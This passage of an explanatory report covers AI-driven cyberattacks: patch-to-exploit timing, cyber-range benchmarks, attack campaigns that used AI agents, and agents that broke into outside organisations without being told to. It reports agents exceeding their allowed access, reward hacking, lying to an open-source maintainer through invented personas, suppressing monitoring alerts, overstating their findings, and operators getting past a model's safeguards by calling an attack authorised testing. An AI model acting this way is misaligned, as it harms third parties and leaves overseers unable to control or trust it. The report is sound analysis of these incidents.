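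VulnCheck sells security products, and its count should be treated with caution. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 as all the project's fixes, which can't be right, since Mozilla alone patched more than that. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without anybody updating the record. But Anthropic itself had said in May that maintainers were becoming a bottleneck, and some of them reportedly asked it to send reports more slowly. The day after VulnCheck published its count, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is even better at finding vulnerabilities.

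### What a patch tells an attacker

Repairing the toy program takes one new line, which checks that the name has no more than eight letters. Anyone who compares the two versions will see that line and know what was wrong, and that every computer still running the old version has the flaw.

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains why AI is so well suited to finding exploitable flaws from patches. Someone looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program without knowing whether it contains a flaw, while someone with a patch only has to read the two versions and the maker's notes. Comparing them is slow work for a person, but a model can do much of it. Google's researchers have found a system, exploit_agent, that does this and then attacks unpatched websites without human involvement.

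Google's wider figures are consistent with this, but less conclusive. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so n-days account for more than half of the monthly increase. Google's researchers say only that it is possible AI explains this.

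The sooner attackers have a working exploit, the more unpatched servers they can reach. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 servers have a flaw on the day its patch comes out, and each day their owners patch 20% of those still exposed. After *t* days, 10,000 × 0.8^*t* servers remain exposed. The last column of the table shows the result if owners patch 40% a day instead.

| Exploit ready after | Exposed servers, 20% repaired daily | Exposed servers, 40% repaired daily |
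|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 days | about 4,100 | about 1,300 |
| 14 days | about 440 | about 8 |

An attacker who needs one day instead of 14 to build a working exploit finds about 18 times as many exposed servers. One day is realistic. According to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026), researchers using AI had working exploits for two flaws in the printing software PaperCut within a day.

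### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same tools to speed up repairs, and in the illustration this would offset the attacker's gains if both sides sped up equally. If the attacker needs 7 days instead of 14 and owners double the daily repair rate, about 280 servers are left exposed instead of 440. But an attacker who needs only one day is 14 times as fast, and owners would have to repair about 96% of the servers on the first day to keep the number exposed down to 440.

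AI will probably speed up the writing of exploits more than the installation of patches. Writing an exploit mostly involves reading and testing code, which models are good at. Installing a patch on a hospital's server also requires finding the server, checking that the patch won't break anything, and choosing a time when staff can do without it. AI can help with some of this, but the hospital still has to find time to take the server offline.

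The illustration is unfair to defenders in that it begins when the patch comes out, and so leaves out the flaws that developers fix before release. Schneier's optimism rests on those early fixes. Developers also have the source code, which attackers often lack, and a single fix can protect every user. This is the best argument for the optimists, and Firefox is a good example, since most copies of a browser update themselves soon after a release.

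When software is already in use, finding a flaw can start a race between attackers and the customers who need to install the patch. An AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. The agent's owners were right to report the flaw, which attackers might have found anyway. But customers who hadn't installed the patch were in more immediate danger after the disclosure than before it.

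AI probably favours defenders where a developer can search the code for flaws early and update every copy automatically, but attackers where thousands of owners have to install each update themselves, and most of all where nobody maintains the software any more. This is consistent with Schneier's forecast, but the evidence so far does not show how long the dangerous transition he expects will last.

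John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, argues in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that defenders can't keep up manually and will have to use AI agents too. In the illustration, that would mean letting software write and install patches without waiting for anyone's approval. This would shorten the race considerably, but it would also send any wrong patch to every server at once. The better systems of 2025 still got about one patch in six wrong in ways their own tests didn't catch.

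## AI in simulated and real attacks

Finding a flaw is only the start of most break-ins. The intruders at Equifax also had to explore an unfamiliar network, collect passwords and work out what was worth copying. Researchers test how much of this work AI can do by building simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*, and having agents attack them.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network for them to attack. An attack takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. An attack that stopped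 at step 22 would not take over the network, but it would still be a serious problem for a real company.

AISI also estimates how fast this ability is growing. It measures the length of a security task by the time a human expert needs for it, and tracks the longest tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI added that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had gone well beyond even the faster trend. The estimate changed too much in three months to be a reliable basis for forecasts, though so far growth has only been faster than expected.

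In a June 2026 test, 19 AI models tried to break into 300 servers. According to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026), each agent had general security tools but no prior knowledge of its target. Every server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three secure ones, so the agent had to work out which to attack. The weakest model broke into 32 servers (10.7%) and the strongest into 208 (69.3%). Models that were more capable overall were also better at breaking in, which supports the suspicion that hacking skill tends to rise with general ability, at least among large language models.

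Success rates were much lower in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests whether agents can break in through websites and whether they can go further once inside. GPT-5.5, the best of six systems, solved 16.1% of the website tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that began after a break-in. The researchers concluded that such systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers", although the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular software. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyber ability, and probably understate what today's best systems can do.

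The gap between 69.3% and 16.1% comes more from differences between the tests than from differences between the models. Tech Times cites a similar gap within one benchmark, CAIBench, where models scored about 70% on security questions but 20% to 40% in multi-step attack and defence exercises.

### What the simulations leave out

Every server in the June test had an exploitable flaw, but many real servers don't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 in 50 servers on some part of the internet has a flaw as easy to exploit as those in the test. The best model, which succeeded 69.3% of the time in the test, would then break into about 1.4% of the servers it tried. At that rate, an agent that tried 20,000 servers would still break into about 277 of them.

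Neither the 300 servers nor AISI's range had active defenders, and models on AISI's range were not penalised for setting off alarms. Real networks may have software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour, barriers between departments, and staff who can disconnect a machine when they notice an intruder. A result from such a range shows that an agent can find its way through a network, but it gives very little evidence about whether anyone would have stopped it.

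Agents may also pass some tests by recalling solutions they saw in training. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested agents on three practice machines that anyone can download, all with full published solutions. The researchers scored each stage and read the transcripts to see how far the agents got, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out recall.

In other ways, ranges may understate the danger. A test gives an agent a fixed target and a limited number of attempts, while a criminal can pay for more attempts, switch to an easier victim, or help the agent when it gets stuck. In *AgentCyberRange*, more concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on the website tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the others.

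### Specialised systems and frontier models

All these results come from general-purpose models. Most of the specialised hacking systems that researchers have studied are also general-purpose models, with specialised software built around them, so they are a weaker test of the claim about narrow AI.

*APT-Agent* (2026) describes software that guides a model through the stages of an attack. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the software succeeded in 59 of 70 attempts against seven services. With the same model, the earlier programs PentestGPT and Script Kiddie succeeded in 13 and 34 attempts, respectively. The surrounding software can evidently make a model that is mediocre at hacking fairly reliable, at least against simple targets.

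Dhakal (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, is more cautious about such designs. The same software performs substantially better with newer models, so a design can get credit for gains that came from the model. Dhakal recommends that researchers first run an ordinary coding agent with the same model, then see how much the specialised version adds.

The *APT-Agent* comparison used only one model, so it can't show whether a small model, or one trained only for security work, would match a frontier model. The strictest form of the claim is that a system that can only hack can be dangerous, and the evidence for this still comes mainly from Mayhem and similar systems.

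Real attackers sometimes give a small general-purpose model one very limited job. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. The model replies with where to tap or swipe. This takes very little skill, because the attacker has already put the program on the phone and supplies the goal. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store and disabled the accounts behind it.

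Other attackers take a capable general-purpose model and add specialised knowledge for a narrow use. Google saw some of them experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains a digest of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports and is meant to make the model examine code more like an expert.

### The zero-day of May 2026

In the real cases, people did anything from nearly all of the work to just setting up a system and leaving it to run. With the zero-day that Google reported in May, people did most of the work.

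Criminals had been planning to attack many organisations through a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Google found their script, which exploited an undisclosed flaw to get past two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, though the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's makers, who patched the flaw, and says its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered with the exploit.

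Google inferred with "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The script was full of explanatory notes, was laid out tidily like a textbook, and included a made-up severity score.

These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google's better argument that a model found the flaw is based on the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose but didn't cause a crash. Language models are good at noticing such contradictions and fuzzers are bad at it, but experienced people notice them too.

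### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic reported its best-known case, in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators got around the model's safeguards partly by telling it that it was testing defences for a legitimate security firm. They chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

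Because the attackers used Anthropic's service, the company could see what they asked for and what the model did. Anthropic inferred from unpublished evidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The 80% to 90% figure is an estimate that depends on how one weighs a thousand quick scans against one decision about whom to attack.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had named no victims and released none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders check the story or look for the same intruders. Some also doubted how new the operation was, since it relied largely on ordinary, freely available tools. The criticism about missing evidence is fair, but the gaps make the details uncertain and don't show that the campaign was invented. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords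 that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

### The PaperCut attacks

Less than a year later, outside researchers documented a campaign with hundreds of agents and far more victims. In late August 2026, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's printing software, and the company released emergency patches. Four days after the flaws became public, a new attacker began breaking into servers whose owners hadn't installed the patches.

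Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports findings from GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic. The attacker, apparently a Russian speaker, built a private copy of a vulnerable network to practise on, then used agents running on OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model. He went from an empty workspace to his first real victim in under four hours. Once the full campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

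GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. More than half of the victims were in education, probably because many PaperCut customers are schools and universities.

| Result | Organisations or victims | Share of 395 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 395 | 100% |
| Attacker took usernames or passwords | 280 | 71% |
| Attacker took deeper system secrets | 147 | 37% |
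| Attacker gained control of the Windows network | 12 | 3% |

The last row may understate what agents can do after they break in. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* reports that the attacker kept setting the goals and deciding what to do with each break-in, and that some compromised organisations saw no further activity for days because he hadn't returned to them. The agents may have failed at the other 383, or he may never have told them to continue. Where they did gain control of the network, the fastest takeover took 5 minutes, and one at an American high school took 7.

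GreyNoise found that the agents also attacked organisations in several of the 28 countries the attacker had listed as ones to avoid, including Russia and China. It describes this as "agents gone wild", but it is unclear from the victims alone why the list failed. The agents may have ignored it, which would be an unsanctioned action, or looked up a server's location and got the wrong country, which would be an accident.

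The PaperCut case is better evidence than GTG-1002 of what AI can do for a criminal, because it includes counts of victims and timings for individual break-ins. Still, the account comes from one company, GreyNoise, which sells security services. It also doesn't show how long the same person would have needed without AI. Ordinary scripts can attack hundreds of servers very quickly once an exploit works, so the 26 seconds are less remarkable than the four hours of preparation.

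In September, Google described another case of quick preparation. ITPro reports that a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours, using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for agents.

### ARTEX and similar frameworks

The PaperCut attacker assembled his own system. Since the summer of 2026, other attackers have been able to download one.

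ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, explains that a user describes a goal in plain language and ARTEX divides it into tasks for several agents. The user has little to do after that. The FBI says this lets attackers with minimal expertise run several complex operations at once, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

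ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers examined. They are cheap, capable enough, and apparently don't refuse when a user describes the work as penetration testing. Their popularity suggests that many attackers don't need the most capable model available, let alone AGI. The FBI calls the components of ARTEX "super intelligence" agents, which is misleading.

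*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) identifies the program's developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The developer denied responsibility for other people's crimes and removed the code from GitHub in October, but copies and a paid version were already in circulation.

Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that it is unclear from that figure how many belonged to criminals, because legitimate testers use the program too.

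The FBI links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike found a group it calls VAPOR PANDA using ARTEX with DeepSeek from 17 October. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that the campaign targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into some systems and installed malicious software, though the group presumably broke into fewer organisations than it targeted.

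Copies of an FBI alert differ on what happened to more than 2,250 customer accounts in an attack on users of a ConnectWise backup service. One copy says the attack "enabled access to" the accounts, while the text reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes "attempted sign-ins" to them. IBTimes UK also treats the figure as a count of attempts. That is the safer reading, and it makes the incident much less serious than if all those accounts had been broken into.

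The agents' own accounts of their success are unreliable too. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon recorded agents attacking decoy computers it had set up to attract intruders. It had moderate confidence that they were running on ARTEX. The agents were looking for the keys that customers use to pay for commercial AI models, and used stolen keys to fund further searches. They also claimed successes outside the decoys, but Amazon couldn't verify them. These claims deserve some scepticism, since Claude invented passwords in the GTG-1002 case.

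Attackers who steal access to AI models avoid a cost that would otherwise limit them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that intruders who used victims' accounts to run AI models sometimes incurred charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million before anyone stopped them. Underground shops resell the stolen access.

Google has seen attackers use two competitors of ARTEX, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. One attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and another used a modified version of PentAGI to look for weaknesses at many organisations in Asia. In both cases, people ran the operation and the framework automated parts of it.

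*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking ARTEX to any of the outages at Microsoft 365, several American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration. Some readers may have suspected a link because the outages coincided with the FBI's alert.

### exploit_agent

Three days after the FBI's alert, Google announced that it had for the first time seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". Two months earlier, it had said it knew of no fully autonomous system of this kind in use against real targets.

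Google's evidence came from a server that the attacker had left exposed. The server held exploit_agent, the system that turns patches into attacks, along with data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and removing other intruders' back doors. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a settings file were in Russian. They included a description of the system as a "pilot" and an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user.

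Google found both the attack software and stolen data, but has not publicly connected the two. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't name the operator, say how many organisations were affected, or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent had obtained the data. The operator could have stolen it with the password-guessing scripts on the same server. The announcement is good evidence that somebody built and used such a system, but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

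The phrase "without a human in the loop" refers only to the path from a new patch to an attack. A person still had to build the system, pay for the models or steal access to them, and decide what to do with the stolen data. Even so, exploit_agent goes further than the PaperCut attacks, because each new patch can set off another attack without the operator knowing that the patch exists.

Google seems to regard exploit_agent as an early version of something worse. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, which would mean by May 2027.

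### How much of the rise AI explains

Google's count of exploited zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August alone.

The increase is less steady than the two averages suggest. If the average of 11 covers January to August, there were about 88 zero-days in that period. A quarter of them came in August, and the other seven months averaged between nine and ten. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports 90 for 2025, down from an earlier record of 100 in a year, which is 8.3 a month. Until August, 2026 was only somewhat worse than that record year, in which AI can have played little part. The August rise could be the beginning of a trend, the work of a few busy groups, or chance.

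The individual cases do little to explain the rise. Google has linked AI to the zero-day it reported in May, but the criminals may never have used it, and if they didn't, it shouldn't be counted. Attackers exploited the PaperCut flaws as zero-days, but the campaign that used AI agents began after the patches were released. However, few attackers reveal their methods. Google recognised the May script as AI-written only because its author had left in the model's chatty notes and an invented score, which a more careful criminal would have deleted.

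Better detection may account for some of the rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns in its review of 2025 that its figures cover only the exploitation it tracks and may change as researchers discover past incidents. If defenders are using AI to search for intruders, they will find attacks they would once have missed. Defenders' AI also finds new flaws, which attackers can try to exploit once they are disclosed. Google says that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August.

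Google says its Threat Intelligence Group's study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), shows that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of discovery and exploitation. Its researchers say only that AI may explain the rise in exploited flaws. This more careful statement fits the evidence better. AI has certainly made some attacks on known flaws faster, as in the PaperCut case, but nobody has shown what share of the additional zero-days it accounts for.

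Published exploits are an even poorer measure of the danger, because many of them don't work. On 21 October, patches came out for two flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits for the flaws then appeared online and failed when people tried them. AI probably wrote most of them. They did no direct harm, but security staff had to check each one in case it was real.

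### Noisy attacks and slow defenders

Google says the methods in these attacks are mostly old. The frameworks look for simple vulnerabilities, unpatched software and stolen passwords, and change their approach when something fails. The FBI adds that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as a supplier's login page or an old service that nobody has checked for years. A large company can have dozens of these systems even if its main website has excellent security.

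The agents are also easy to notice. They send a lot of traffic, try things that no sensible employee would, and leave recognisable traces in their code. In some ARTEX intrusions, security software stopped the agents when they tried to reach the computers that control the Windows network. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google expects espionage groups that depend on secrecy to use such systems selectively, because the noise and the details the models invent make the systems unreliable.

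Google sells the kind of AI defences that it says organisations will need, and it promoted them alongside its November findings. This is a reason to be wary of its forecast and of phrases like "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but less of a reason to doubt the limitations it describes, since those do little to help its sales.

An alarm protects a network only if somebody responds in time. A school whose security software raises an alarm at two in the morning may have nobody at work until eight, so an agent that needs seven minutes to take over the network can succeed even if it is easy to detect.

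## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company although nobody had asked them to, whereas the PaperCut attacker had wanted his agents to break in. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI disclosed cases of their own that were similar to OpenAI's.

### How an ordinary goal leads to harm

An agent with no hostile aim can harm a stranger if its score depends only on the outcome, the intended way to reach that outcome is hard, and harming others carries no penalty.

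Suppose a mother pays her son a pound for every book he finishes, and checks by asking him for a summary. He finds that most books have one on the back cover, and repeats it instead of reading the book. In AI, meeting the measure of success in a way the designer did not intend is called *reward hacking*. Here it costs the mother only a few pounds. But if the summaries were in a neighbour's locked study, and she paid him whether or not he broke in, her scheme would give him no reason to stay out.

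The same reasoning can be written as a simple formula. If *p* is the chance that a method passes the test, *h* the harm it does to others and *w* the weight the scoring gives to that harm, the method is worth

*p* − *w* × *h*

When *w* is zero, a break-in with a 10% chance of passing is worth more than honest work with a 5% chance. When the task is impossible, honest work is worth nothing, so any break-in with some chance of passing is worth more. Raising *w* helps only if the scorer detects the harm.

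Models can pick up the habit without making this calculation, because training makes whatever earned a reward more likely to happen again. OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the July attack. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but got hold of the original and copied it. Another had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. Training rewarded both, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common as training went on.

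### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, had no part in the test that led to the attack. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

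About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR on its inquiry with Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

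Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 parts of the live system that handles Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and keys, read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

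The two accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the flags. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, says they found it in less than four hours. But the agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show them how to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, without breaking into Hugging Face.

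METR's reading of the motive is more convincing because it explains why agents that had the answers kept going. It also draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned. But the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't read most of these records themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught the model making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions.

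Impossible tasks were an important cause of the break-ins. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. If both that estimate and the 22% figure are right, models have passed some of these tasks in other ways.

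The wish for a high score doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that might help the others but would probably make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to situations where they weren't supposed to cooperate. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

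METR found that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% quickly took part. METR's evidence contradicts an earlier report in July by Fortune (2026) that the models, which it said were just completing a task, hadn't known they were hacking.

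### Other organisations' agents

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model, the newest, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

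Three incidents in 141,006 tests is about one in 47,000. This rate doesn't measure how willing the models were to attack outsiders, because in most tests they presumably never had the chance.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so its case gives a better idea of how often agents attack when they can. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models whose safety filters were off. It counted 19 actions against real targets outside the exercise, spread over 10 runs (8%). Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that 17 were by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other five models took none.

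In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the maintainers and invented several people to win them over. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for its independent review. When a real person objected in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer saw what the code did and rejected it. The episode lasted 34.5 hours. The agent also sent files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them.

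In this case the agent moved from hacking to social engineering because the next obstacle was a person. No one had told it to deceive anybody, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. AISI is not sure when, or how fully, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real. Either way, a maintainer with less time to read the code might have approved it.

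NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found that its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI also faces an allegation that its models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

That allegation comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew the models were dangerous. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents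 the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims concern the company's conduct, so the state doesn't have to determine what an agent intended.

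The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations differently, but the ordered changes probably matter more than the fines.

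Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The reply is partly fair, but other companies' failures don't rebut the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the same conclusion as the suit from OpenAI's own report. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

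No court has yet ruled on the allegations in the case. California has also been examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Other states have started asking questions too. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes a letter in which their attorneys general objected to OpenAI's testing without the usual filters. The complaint against OpenAI is that an experimental model got out of an internal test. A press release about the coalition, Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly says that OpenAI "released" the model.

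### Bad tests or early loss of control

On one reading, these incidents are failures of goals and test design, and have little to do with general intelligence. People set impossible tasks, scored only the result, switched off the filters, connected test machines to the internet by mistake and didn't act on alarms. Reward hacking is also an old problem that OpenAI was writing about a decade ago, when AI systems were far weaker. The remedies are therefore ordinary: checking that tasks can be solved, isolating the machines properly, penalising harm to outsiders, and stopping the test when an alarm goes off.

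On the other reading, the break-ins are early forms of the loss of control that people fear from general systems. The agents knew that nobody wanted the attack. They gathered passwords and access that their tasks didn't require, because these might be useful, and they organised hundreds of other agents, with one agent sending out hundreds of assignments. A misconfigured test can explain how agents reached the internet, but not why nine in ten of those in contact with the others joined in. The complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

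The July attack was neither catastrophic nor irreversible. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and many had already stopped when their runs ended. They also showed little sign of seeking power for its own sake. The agent that handed out those assignments was acting on the possibility that Hugging Face's computers were connected to its test. When other agents found no connection, it seems to have stopped pursuing those computers, whereas an AI seeking control of as many computers as possible would have had reason to continue. Its run ended soon afterwards, however, so it may just have run out of time.

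The first reading better explains the causes, and the second is a better guide to what to expect if those causes remain. The two are compatible, because many fears about general systems also start from a badly chosen goal. The cases differ mainly in how much the system can do and whether anyone can still stop it. Better tests would have prevented the July attack, but they wouldn't remove a willingness to harm outsiders from a model that had already learned it.

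These incidents don't show that a narrow system would do the same, because all the models were general-purpose and needed that breadth to divide up work or impersonate a satisfied reviewer. They do show that a system can cause this kind of trouble before it is AGI, since they happened before the September announcement that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

### What the test conditions explain

Most of the known incidents happened during hacking tests. An agent that has been told to attack one computer is more likely to attack another that it shouldn't than an agent whose task involves no hacking, such as filling in a tax return. Developers also keep detailed records of hacking tests and search them for problems, so these tests may be over-represented among the known cases.

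Safeguards also make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software its customers use. A hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, though seven might have failed without others to learn from. This is weak evidence about other situations, because OpenAI has the most to gain from the result and it comes from the same test that went wrong.

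The agent's reason to attack a stranger came from its task and training, not from the missing filters. A filter that blocks hacking can stop an attack, but some people will always run models without filters, including the criminals who already choose models that don't refuse.

Agents have also shown signs of the same behaviour outside hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent working on a spreadsheet during training couldn't open some linked documents, so it tried to break into one of the few tools it had, and failed. A few days later, another agent needed a protein database and used a stranger's access key to look for it. Neither agent is known to have done any damage, but both were doing tasks that an office or laboratory might give an agent. According to California's complaint, OpenAI also reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts,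 which suggests that the problem is not limited to training and tests.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not cover training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the role training played.

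## Persuasion, deception and manipulation told apart

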